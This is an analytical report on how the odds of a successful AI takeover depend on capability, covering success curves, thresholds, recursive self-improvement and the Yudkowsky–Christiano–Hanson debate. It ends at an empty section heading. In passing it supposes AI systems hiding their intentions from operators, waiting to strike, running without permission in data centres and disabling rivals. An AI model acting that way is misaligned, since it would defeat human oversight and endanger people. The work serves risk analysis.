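# How the odds of a successful AI takeover depend on AI capability

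## What is being measured, and why its shape matters

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control against human wishes, and humans can no longer take it back. This report is about how likely AI systems would be to succeed if they tried, and how that likelihood changes as they become more capable. This is a narrower question than whether and when a takeover will happen, which is what most of the argument concerns. The chatbots of 2020 had no chance of succeeding, while a system far better than every human at everything would, on most accounts, have a very good one. People who have thought hard about AI risk disagree about how the odds rise between those two levels. Some expect a slow climb, some a steep one, and others a jump at the point where AI can copy itself, pay for itself or coordinate across many instances.

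### The success curve and its axes

The *success curve* is the probability that a takeover attempt would succeed, as a function of AI capability, given a stated set of human defences. The defences need to be stated because they change the curve. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, once guessed in his running series of short posts, *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, that AIs capable enough to make immediate takeover "very plausible" would arrive about two years after AI speeds up the labour of AI research tenfold. He specified that this was "in the absence of countermeasures". With countermeasures, the same systems would have a lower chance of success.

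The vertical axis needs a criterion for success. Greenblatt counts cases where AIs acquire resources illegitimately, including by a carefully planned, nonviolent capture of governments, but not cases where they end up owning nearly everything through trade. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviews definitions of the related idea of "loss of control" and finds that they differ on whether humans could regain control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which arguably already covers a model that cheats on a test. The International AI Safety Report's definition is stricter, requiring that there be no clear path to regaining control. Takeover, in the sense of control that humans can no longer take back, fits the stricter definitions. A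 looser criterion shifts the whole curve to the left, towards weaker systems, so two people can give very different odds for the same AI even if they agree about what would happen.

The probability of success also depends on whether it covers a single try or a whole campaign. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, gives a formula for the campaign. If each try is independent, the chance that the AI succeeds before humans catch it is P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]. For example, if each try has a 1% chance of success, a 9% chance of being caught and a 90% chance of failing unnoticed, an AI that keeps trying has a 10% chance of succeeding before it is caught. The real figure could be higher, because an AI that fails unnoticed may learn about the defences and do better next time.

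A forecaster's estimate of the odds can follow a different curve from the odds themselves. If a forecaster is certain that the true curve jumps from 0 to 100%, but thinks the jump is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40 and 80 on some capability scale, the forecaster's own probability of success will rise in a straight line across that range, by 2.5 percentage points per unit. A smooth set of published estimates is therefore weak evidence for a smooth curve, since it may only reflect doubt about where the jump is.

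### Trying, and succeeding

The probability of a takeover is the chance that AI systems attempt one multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. The success curve covers only the second factor. A perfectly aligned AI could be very likely to succeed if it attempted a takeover, yet pose almost no takeover risk because it would never try. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a more general version of this formula for AI-enabled attacks, multiplying the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success.

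The factors do affect each other, though. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out what would make a takeover attempt rational from the AI's point of view. He thinks the classic arguments rely heavily on the assumption that the AI could take over very easily, by many different routes. On that assumption, the AI can ignore the consequences of failing. If success is well short of certain, the choice depends on how bad failure would be for the AI and how much better a successful takeover would be than the best peaceful alternative. The odds of success therefore affect whether anyone ever observes an attempt, and a long period without one could mean that the odds are low, that the AI's motives are good, or that it is waiting.

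### Capability and power

The horizontal axis shows capability, or what a system can do, as distinct from power, which is what it can bring about given its access, resources and opponents. Stix and colleagues separate an AI system's intrinsic properties from three extrinsic ones: the setting where people deploy it, its "affordances" (the means of acting on the world available to it) and its permissions. The same model has a different chance of causing a disaster when it answers questions in a text box than when it administers a power grid.

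The number of copies also matters. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI agents acquire computing resources and use them to set up more agents. When the agents collaborate, their chance of success rises with the size of the group, and above a critical population the group can grow unchecked even if each agent's ability stays the same. On a plot with individual capability on the horizontal axis, that change would appear as a vertical line.

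A success curve describes how capability converts into power, and it holds only for a stated level of access, number of copies and set of defences. When people say that "capability" jumped, they sometimes mean that one of these conditions changed.

### Three candidate shapes

On the **gradual** view, each step in capability adds a modest amount to the odds. Some systems would have a 10% chance of success, noticeably more capable ones 30%, and still more capable ones 50%. For a long stretch of development, a takeover attempt could succeed but would probably fail. Humans would have time to encounter many intermediate systems.

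In the **steep but continuous** view, the odds follow an S-shaped curve. They stay close to zero over a wide range of capability, climb steeply within a narrow band, and then flatten near the top. The odds pass through every intermediate value, but few systems ever fall in that range. Simple formulas that convert two sides' strengths into chances of winning can produce this shape without any special event along the way.

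On the **discontinuous** view, the odds of success jump at some level of capability. They might be 5% just below that level and 60% just above it, with no level of capability at which they are 30%. Proponents usually link the jump to a threshold, a capability level at which a process changes in kind, for example from dying out to growing. But a threshold doesn't guarantee a jump in the odds. A population of AI copies that has only just begun to grow could still be small, slow and easy to remove, in which case the slope of the success curve would change at the threshold but the curve would have no gap.

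The *steepness* of a curve is how little added capability it takes to raise the odds from 10% to 90%. Most of the difficulty is that nobody can simply look this number up.

### From time to capability to odds

Nobody experiences the success curve directly. What people live through is calendar time, during which capability grows and the odds follow. If S is the success curve, c is capability and t is time, then with defences held fixed the chain rule of calculus gives

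dS/dt = (dS/dc) × (dc/dt).

The odds change at a rate equal to the slope of the success curve times the rate of capability growth. Fast AI progress and a steep curve are separate claims, though they can look identical to an outside observer.

Suppose that in one world, AI capability grows by 20 points a year and each point adds 2 percentage points to the odds of a successful takeover. In another, capability grows by only 5 points a year, but each point adds 8 percentage points. In both worlds the odds rise by 40 percentage points a year, going from 10% to 90% in two years. If each new model generation brings 10 points of capability, developers in the first world build four generations during those two years and can study each one, while developers in the second build only one.

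Defences, meaning whatever humans do to lower the odds, are an extra term subtracted from the rise. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* points out that raising the capability AIs need for a takeover gives people more time, in which they might make progress on alignment, or notice that the systems are misaligned and slow down. Pushing the curve 10 points to the right gives them six more months in the first world and two more years in the second.

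The usual terms "fast" and "slow takeoff" blur these distinctions. Larsen calls them unclear and cites Paul Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. He finds the cut-off arbitrary and objects that people tacitly attach other claims to it, such as that the public will have woken up during a slow takeoff. He would rather discuss dated milestones and the gaps between them. One commenter on his post agrees that the names are bad but defends the spectrum from smooth to sharp as a main crux of disagreement in AI safety for about ten years. Both seem right. Dated milestones describe dc/dt well, but they don't describe the slope of the success curve, and much of the disagreement is about that slope.

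Carlsmith makes a related distinction in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers how AI might go from some level of capability, A, to a much higher and riskier level, B, and separates paths that people often conflate. A "concentrated take-off" leaves one actor with far more powerful AI than anyone else. An "intelligence explosion" is explosive growth in capability driven by AI improving AI. The first concerns who holds the capability and the second how quickly it grows, but neither settles how the odds of a successful takeover vary between A and B.

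### The units problem

Capability has no natural unit. Designers choose how to score it, and any other scoring that ranks systems in the same order is equally legitimate. A claim about how steeply the odds of a successful takeover rise with capability therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies the scale. The same curve looks gentle if the scale is stretched where the odds climb, and steep if it is compressed there. In the extreme case, if each system's score is its own chance of success, every continuous, rising curve becomes a straight line with a slope of one.

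Stix and colleagues' plot of loss-of-control scenarios is a small example of how much the choice of scale can matter. It shows economic damage on a scale from 0 to 100 that follows the logarithm of the dollar amount, with $550 trillion at the top. A loss of $1.4 billion lands at 62 and one of $624 billion at 80. On a plain dollar scale with the same endpoints, both losses would sit within about a tenth of a point of zero. Both scales are valid, and the logarithmic one suits their purpose because the scenarios differ by orders of magnitude, but it should not be used to read off a slope.

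Benchmarks don't provide a usable scale for the capability axis. Simon Goldstein observes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that there is no obvious way to convert the percentage of multiple-choice questions an AI answers correctly into a percentage chance of victory in a conflict.

Smoothly rescaling the capability axis can change how steep the curve is, but it can't add or remove a discontinuity, provided the new scale has no gaps of its own. This is of limited help in practice because AI arrives as a series of separate models, and a few points on a steep curve look the same as a few points on a discontinuous one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that, for ordinary capabilities, a smooth trend can look like a jump when five data points cover many orders of magnitude of scale.

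The DeepMind researchers also discuss jumps that come from the choice of metric. Many sudden gains on language-model benchmarks appeared under all-or-nothing scoring, such as requiring an exact match with the right answer, and became smoother with partial credit. But the researchers concede that the all-or-nothing metric is often the one people ultimately care about. That is surely true of takeover, where the vertical axis has no partial-credit version, so a sudden rise in the odds can't be dismissed in the same way.

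Steepness has a meaning when it is measured against a unit from outside the capability scale. Steepness per year affects how long governments have to react. Steepness per model generation determines whether developers will get to examine a system from the middle of the rise in takeover odds, and steepness per unit of computing power ("compute") determines how much a limit on training runs would achieve. Historians of technology have also measured advances in years of previous progress. A search for past discontinuities, which the DeepMind researchers cite, found several advances worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, though it concluded that such events are rare.

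*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* relies on an assumption of "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability grows fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort. Growth may not be smooth over calendar time. If AI automates AI research, research effort may rise so fast that capability leaps from one year to the next while staying on trend against its inputs. The assumption also covers only capability, so the odds of a successful takeover could still follow any of the three shapes as capability grows.

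### When is an AI "takeover-capable"?

Researchers can get around the units problem by defining a level of capability by its consequences and asking when AI will reach it. Some have tried this with the term "takeover-capable AI", and their online discussion produced two rival definitions.

One definition sets a probability bar: an AI is takeover-capable if it would have more than a 25% chance of taking over, supposing it were motivated to try and no other actor had powerful AI. A critic objected that the lack of rivals makes this bar too easy to pass. If any leading AI company or hostile state were guaranteed that nobody else would ever have powerful AI, it might pass 25% with today's systems, by using the time to build better ones. The critic suggested also requiring that the AIs themselves end up holding the power, even if humans help them.

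Under the alternative definition, which uses no number, an AI is takeover-capable when plausible interventions on human-controlled institutions, made within a few months, would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. So a group of AI agents running without permission inside their developer's data centres does not qualify if outsiders could still defeat it by imposing better security on the company. The definition's weakness is the word "plausible". It would be extremely hard to stop a determined great power from building advanced AI in the long run, so the critic asked what intervention could count as preventing a takeover in that case. The reply was that delay should count as success.

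The probability bar is a set chance of a successful takeover, with conditions held fixed. The intervention test depends on whether humans can still lower that chance in time, and therefore on how fast institutions act. This makes it more useful for deciding when to act but harder to apply, since two people can agree about the AI and disagree about the institutions. The gap between the two definitions depends on the shape of the success curve. If the odds rise gradually, an AI could stay at 25% for years while ordinary interventions still work, and it would not differ in any important way from one at 20%. If they rise steeply enough, the same model release might meet both definitions.

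### Power as the chance of winning

The shape of the success curve matters for more than forecasting because it affects which agreements humans and AIs could reach. In the bargaining model of war, which Goldstein applies to conflict between humans and AI, "power is simply the chance of victory, p", so the curve shows how AI power changes with capability. War in this model is a lottery in which the winner takes all the resources except the fraction that the fighting destroys. If the AI side has a 50% chance of victory and war destroys 20% of the resources, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total to each side, and both prefer any deal that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6. The acceptable deals give the AI between 0.08 and 0.28 if its chance of victory is 10%, and between 0.72 and 0.92 if it is 90%. These ranges don't overlap, so no division that both sides would accept at 10% is still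 acceptable to both at 90%. How soon an agreement stops being acceptable depends on how steep the curve is and how fast AI progresses.

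## The view that takeover ability jumps at critical thresholds

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have made the best-known case for a jump. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at essentially every mental task, would kill everyone. In the book's online supplement, they answer the question *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* with "Probably."

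Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI progress looks incremental by some measures. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that the length of the tasks these systems can complete grows roughly exponentially. But they argue that a quantity can rise smoothly while its effects change abruptly. After the fact, researchers could plot steady improvement in the methods behind Go programs, yet AlphaGo's victory over the champion Lee Sedol still shocked people around the world.

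### Small changes in a multiplication factor

Their main illustration is the nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons each neutron produces in the next generation, so N neutrons become N × kⁿ after n generations. If k is 0.99, a million neutrons fall to about 43 in 1,000 generations. If k is 1.01, they grow to about 21 billion. Adding a little uranium raises k smoothly from 0.99 to 1.01, and individual neutrons behave the same way when k is above 1 as when it is below. The same arithmetic applies to anything that multiplies, including AI systems that copy themselves.

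This is a change in kind, but it can happen gradually. At k = 1.01 the population takes about 70 generations to double, so the doubling time depends on how long a generation lasts. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example of the first human-made reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its k reached 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. Growth was that slow because 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

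If each AI generation takes two months to build the next, a k of 1.01 would mean a doubling roughly every twelve years, which is too slow to call an explosion.

Yudkowsky answers that a self-improving AI wouldn't stay at 1.01. He expects a "bottleneck or breakthrough", in which either the AI stalls without outside help, or its improvements make it better at improving itself and k keeps climbing. Some systems would sit on the border between the two and make slow, steady progress, but he thinks the border could be narrow and that such systems would be moving across it. The arithmetic supports him if k does climb. If k starts at 1.01 and rises by 0.01 each generation, the 21,000-fold growth takes 48 generations instead of 1,000, which at two months each is eight years instead of 167. Whether eight years counts as a jump depends on what humans do in that time, and shorter generations would leave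 them far less of it.

Yudkowsky uses the Chicago reactor mostly to make a point about knowledge, and he disclaims any argument by analogy from uranium to minds. Fermi had calculated that the pile would go critical between its 56th and 57th layers, and he could withdraw the control rod a few inches at a time. If he had relied only on past neutron readings, he might have kept adding bricks until it was too late. Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI. This is a good reason to distrust a smooth trend, but it isn't evidence that AI has a threshold.

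### Humans, chimpanzees and the missing piece

Yudkowsky and Soares cite human evolution as evidence that intelligence has thresholds. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and humans have no special engineering module that explains why they can go to the moon. The human brain is three or four times larger, with a more developed prefrontal cortex and some different wiring. These differences evolved through many small steps, yet an enormous gap in power opened up. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, "If it can happen with humans, it can probably happen with AIs too." In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar point about gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas.

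The supplement attributes the gap between humans and chimpanzees mainly to brain size, and raises the possibility that a model three or four times larger might be enough to cross a threshold. In 2013 Yudkowsky instead emphasized the brain's algorithms. He argued that evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so humans would have appeared much sooner if a scaled-up ape brain had been enough. The brain-size explanation is hard to reconcile with AI's record. GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2, so developers have already passed through several fourfold increases, and none of them left humanity in the position of the chimpanzees. If algorithms explain the gap, a threshold could depend on a discovery that can't be predicted from trends in model size.

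The 2013 paper also contains a better argument than the bare comparison. If intelligence had become steadily harder to improve, each advance in the human lineage should have taken much longer than the last, and Yudkowsky sees no sign of that in the fossil record. The brain also uses about 20% of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had stopped being useful, brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient, but they grew. He concludes that returns to intelligence did not fall sharply as humans evolved, and that an AI able to use its gains directly to improve itself further could therefore become more capable quickly.

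Yudkowsky himself raises a serious objection. Individual humans may not be that much cleverer than chimpanzees, and most of the gap between the species may come from large numbers of people accumulating knowledge through speech and writing. That would be a threshold, but it can only be crossed once, and AI systems train on the accumulated writing from the start. The supplement also concedes that language and science, which transformed human life, may not act as thresholds for systems that had some of both from the beginning.

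Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only slightly past the threshold for sharing knowledge. People pass on skills slowly, through speech, text and years of schooling, while AIs might copy them whole. He doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed every important threshold. That seems reasonable, but he admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains.

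As Yudkowsky says, all the most impressive returns to intelligence come from a single species. One case shows that similar brains can end up with very different amounts of power, but it can't show how often this happens or how much added ability it takes. The human case is also a poor example of a sudden change in power. About two million years separate the first humans from the beginning of farming, according to dates that Yudkowsky quotes from the economist Robin Hanson. That is quick for evolution, but whatever threshold human brains crossed, humans gained control of the planet only after their numbers, tools and knowledge had built up over a long time.

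The argument from a missing piece relies less on this history. Human ability may have required many components, each of which had to be good enough before the whole system worked. AI could similarly be held back by one or two weaknesses, such as poor long-term memory or an inability to keep learning, and its overall ability might jump once a developer fixes them. Suppose a project needs five abilities, and an AI's chance of completing it is the product of its reliability at each. With four abilities at 95% and one at 5%, it succeeds about 4% of the time. Raising only the weak ability to 95% increases its chance of success to 77%.

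This argument bears more directly on the success curve than the earlier ones, because a takeover would surely require many abilities together. But in the example, the total rises in proportion to the weak ability, so the odds jump only if that ability does, perhaps because someone finds a new method. If memory improves a little with each model, the odds also rise a little each time. Nobody knows which abilities are missing, or whether any are, so the argument is a reason to prepare for a jump but not much reason to expect one at any particular point.

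### AI that builds better AI

Feedback loops are a common cause of thresholds, and the most discussed loop is in AI research itself. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the term covers everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing most of it. In that broad sense, the loop is already running. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's staff moving from chatbots that wrote short code snippets to agents that write and edit whole files.

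The open question is how strong the loop is. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model it using algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find ways to reach the same capability with less computing power. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find better algorithms. The outcome depends on how much the flow of new improvements increases when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. If the flow increases by less than 1%, the growth rate of efficiency falls over time unless people add more researchers or compute. If it increases by more than 1%, growth speeds up with no added inputs, which they call a "self-sustaining acceleration".

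The model therefore has a threshold at 1, as a neutron chain reaction does, but below it AI keeps improving at a declining rate, whereas the chain reaction dies out. The model also shows why Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. AI could do all of the research without accelerating progress if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

To estimate where things stand, Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into a product of three terms and ask whether it exceeds 1:

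(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

They put the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to that score, so the loop sustains itself if seven more points would roughly triple research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

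The middle term is the hardest to measure, and their estimate is rough. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly benefit engineers. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%.

That figure could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and labour is only one input to research, alongside compute for experiments. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would lower the figure to about 4%. But 9% is an average, and the benefit seems to be growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the figure would be about 19% per point, which is over the threshold.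 In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Other evidence is also mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But METR got a less impressive result when it gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, AI agents have so far made only small contributions. The models started from a version that human contributors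 had already made 33 times faster through 82 improvements, so the result may partly reflect how hard the remaining improvements are to find.

Even if the loop crosses the threshold, it may fall back below it. Suppose that training involves two processes whose costs add up, and AI can improve only one of them. If the two start with equal costs, making that one infinitely efficient only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI begins to improve the other process too. A shortage of compute could have the same effect, since some algorithms help only in very large training runs.

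They also think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI may improve quickly at tasks whose answers computers can easily check, such as mathematics and making code run faster, but slowly at messier work. This distinction is important for takeover because an AI that is superb at optimising training runs might still be mediocre at deceiving people, running organisations or winning conflicts. However, a narrow system might eventually find the methods that make a broad one possible.

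### Speed is not steepness

The research loop makes capability grow faster, but it does not by itself change how the odds of a successful takeover depend on capability. A system with a given level of capability has the same chance of taking over against the same defences whether it arrives in six months or five years.

Speed can change the odds indirectly. If humans would have used the five years to strengthen their defences, the early arrival leaves those defences weaker. Cunningham and colleagues list the loss of time for technical and social safeguards among the dangers of acceleration. Speed can also change how far one AI is ahead of everyone else. Bostrom calls a lead a *decisive strategic advantage* if it is large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. In *Superintelligence*, he asks whether the front-runner in AI would get one, and treats the speed of the takeoff as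 central to the answer.

Yudkowsky describes a scenario in which the leading AI is only seven days ahead of its nearest competitor, but a late spike in its growth gives it a large technological advantage, and it shuts down or restricts its rivals. The size of the advantage depends on how fast capability grows relative to the length of the lead. A project that is seven days ahead is about 1.3% more capable than its follower if capability doubles every year, but 128 times as capable if it doubles every day. The advantage can grow this much even if the lead in time and the relationship between capability and power stay the same.

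Yudkowsky contrasts this with a view he associates with Hanson, in which many AI projects share and sell their improvements, those behind catch up easily and no single system gets far ahead. In 2013 he leaned towards the local version, mainly because he expected very large returns to self-improvement, but he granted that Hanson's was "not completely unthinkable". The evidence on the research loop, which bears on that expectation, doesn't yet decisively favour either side. Hanson's scenario isn't necessarily safe for humans. As Yudkowsky points out, improvements that pass easily between AIs don't transfer to human brains, so humans could fall behind all of the AIs together.

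In the local scenario, Yudkowsky argues that an AI crosses "a threshold of great material capability" once it can predict protein structures or finds some other route to molecular manufacturing. After that it no longer needs human industry, and what happens depends mainly on what it wants. At that threshold, a small gain in problem-solving would bring a very large gain in power, which could make the odds of a successful takeover jump. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020, but molecular manufacturing did not follow. This doesn't refute the scenario, because AlphaFold is a specialised tool with no goals, but it suggests that several hard steps lie between a breakthrough and the power it is supposed to bring. The odds could rise gradually as AI masters those steps.

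### A conclusion that does not need thresholds

Yudkowsky and Soares write in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement that thresholds "don't matter all that much" to their main argument, that superintelligence would kill everyone. They think an AI is fairly likely to improve itself to superintelligence at unprecedented speed, but their argument needs only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humans. It concerns the highest levels of capability, where they expect the odds of a successful takeover to be overwhelming. The argument is compatible with either a gradual rise or a jump in the odds before that point, so doubts about thresholds don't weaken it, and it provides no evidence for a jump.

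They use thresholds to argue for acting early. They compare waiting until AI is slightly better than every human at every mental task to watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken when the hominids are halfway to the moon. A very steep rise in ability without thresholds would justify the same urgency, but a gradual rise would justify less.

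## The view that the odds rise gradually

People hold the gradual view for different reasons. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once led work at OpenAI on training language models from human feedback, expects weaker versions of any dangerous AI to arrive first and spread through the economy. The economist Robin Hanson expects capability to come from many small innovations with many owners. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that power depends on access, which people grant slowly. Each argument could be wrong even if the others are right, and they don't all support the same conclusion about takeover.

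### Weaker versions come first

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, affecting economic growth and military power almost as much as the more intelligent one would. If both claims are true, an overwhelmingly capable AI will appear in a world that its predecessors have already changed, rather than in one like that of 2018.

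This would make the odds of success rise more gradually in two ways. Many systems would have middling odds, and defences would improve along with the AI, partly because defenders would use AI too. The second effect accounts for much of the gradual rise. Christiano thinks that even a crude general AI would almost certainly have gained a decisive strategic advantage if someone had introduced it to the world of 2018. His curve therefore climbs early against the defences of 2018, and the gradual rise he expects is against defences that keep improving.

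In Yudkowsky and Christiano's (2021) exchange about the essay, Yudkowsky accepts that there are always precursors but denies that their effects are in proportion to how close they come to the final technology. An hour before the Chicago reactor went critical, it was almost critical but of little use as a source of power. An AI built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not be 95% as good as one built on all 20. Yudkowsky asks for an example of a company that preceded Amazon, had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas, and is now worth a tenth as much.

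He also imagines an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It does nothing suspicious because it doesn't want to get caught, but it would strike if it were very certain it could hide everything. This example is mostly about whether an AI attempts a takeover, so it doesn't settle whether the odds of success rise gradually. It does weaken one of the main attractions of the gradual view, though, which is that humans would get to learn from failed attempts. If AIs with a 30% chance of success prefer to wait, the odds could pass through 30% without anyone seeing an attempt fail.

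Events since 2021 have partly supported Christiano. Companies now rely on AI agents for work such as writing software, and none of those agents has shown the ability to take over. However, his definition of a slow takeoff has the economy doubling over four years, which requires growth of about 19% a year, and nothing like that has happened. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay around 5% a year until a sudden end, so ordinary growth figures don't count against him. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

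Christiano also answers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, arguing that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to do science, so that ability could shoot up as a side effect. AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so he expects it to improve steadily. Yudkowsky replies that a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain did produce far broader abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that AI research might come across a similar change.

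Christiano's answer seems weaker for takeover than for economic growth. Developers don't train AI to be good at overthrowing humans, so by his reasoning that ability is a side effect, the kind of thing he expects to improve suddenly. If seizing control takes mostly the planning, programming and persuasion that customers pay for, the odds should still rise about as steadily as the products improve. If it also takes skills that no customer wants, such as evading monitoring, those skills could improve much less steadily.

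### The record of past technologies

The case for gradual change rests partly on the historical claim that technologies rarely leap ahead of their trends. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) looked for exceptions in 38 trends across about 21 areas of technology. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 is 200 units higher, which is 100 years of progress at the old rate. Because only five years had passed, the jump is a 95-year discontinuity. The investigation called a discontinuity "large" if it was worth at least 100 years, and "robust" if it appeared to be a clear break from the earlier trend.

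| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | At least 100 years and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large, robust discontinuities, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental ballistic missile. About a third of the trends had at least one, but the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to jump, so the share should be lower for technology in general. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, wrote that large discontinuities were more common than she previously thought, "though still not that common". On average, the large, robust discontinuities accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, image recognition and computer chess, had a jump worth even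 ten years of progress.

The study also gives some support to Christiano's point about side effects. The 16 trends in secondary features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged two large discontinuities each, while the six trends that roughly tracked a product's purpose had none. Whether a jump appears can also depend on the measure, as it does with nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives by weight rose from roughly half that of TNT to twice that of TNT, then jumped to about 4,500 times in 1945. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

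So we shouldn't expect a jump by default in any one measure of AI progress. But the success curve relates odds to capability, while the study tracked performance over time, and some of the jumps it found came from smooth underlying progress. Grace's best example is the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909, but it couldn't fly far. Planes got faster for 16 years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none had the range. The first plane to cross was about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

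A takeover is like an ocean crossing in that getting 80% of the way doesn't count. If a takeover had one strict requirement, comparable to a plane's range, the odds of success could jump while every underlying skill improved smoothly. But even the range needed to cross the Atlantic wasn't perfectly strict. A plane with slightly too little range might make it with a tailwind, so the chance of success rises over a band of ranges rather than at a single point. Grace adds that someone who had followed the narrower trend could have seen such a jump coming. Similarly, tracking the skills needed for a takeover might give people a warning that they wouldn't get from the odds alone.

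### Many innovations, many owners

Hanson debated Yudkowsky on these questions in 2008. In his view, "intelligence" names a large collection of tools and knowledge, most of which people build up piece by piece. No single piece adds much, so discovering one gives its owner only a small lead, and others soon copy it or buy it. If an AI's ability rests on 1,000 equally important innovations, a company that has ten of them to itself is about 1% ahead. To pull far ahead, it would have to out-invent the rest of the world combined, which companies in other industries practically never do. Hanson has also argued that citations are distributed among papers in much the same way across fields, which suggests that big breakthroughs are no more dominant in AI than elsewhere.

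His argument assumes that the contributions of separate innovations add together. If abilities multiply instead, as in the earlier example of a project that needs five of them, the innovation that fixes the weakest ability could contribute far more than one part in a thousand.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a related argument about states in *Against racing to AGI*. They imagine AI advancing through numbered capability levels, and suggest that a decisive strategic advantage may more plausibly come from a wide gap, such as having level 30 when the rival has level 15, than from a lead of one level. People who want their country to win the race seem to assume that, at some level N, a one-level lead is enough. Suppose that equal rivals each have a 50% chance of winning and that every level of lead adds three percentage points. A one-level lead then gives a 53% chance, and a 15-level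 lead gives 95%.

They doubt that anyone could easily open up such a gap. Each advance at the frontier may be harder than the last, while rivals can train their own systems on the leader's outputs, steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. They put AI companies at level two or three of a five-level security framework, in which the highest level would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

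This reasoning assumes that both sides' AI keeps improving. Humans without AI effectively stay at one level, so the AI's lead over them grows with every step. In the example, its chance of winning rises three points at a time until it reaches 95%, even though no single step is decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it plausible that very advanced AI would dominate competitors who had only current AI. The capability-level argument therefore supports a gradual rise in the odds but doesn't limit how high they can go. The odds stay low only if humans have their own AI that is close to the frontier and that they can trust.

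An intelligence explosion could quickly open a wide gap (see the previous section). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such an explosion would also raise the risk of humans losing control, in which case no state would hold the advantage. That is a good reason for a state not to race, but it doesn't show that a takeover is unlikely, since the AI might hold the advantage instead.

### Access, hardware and the pace of adoption

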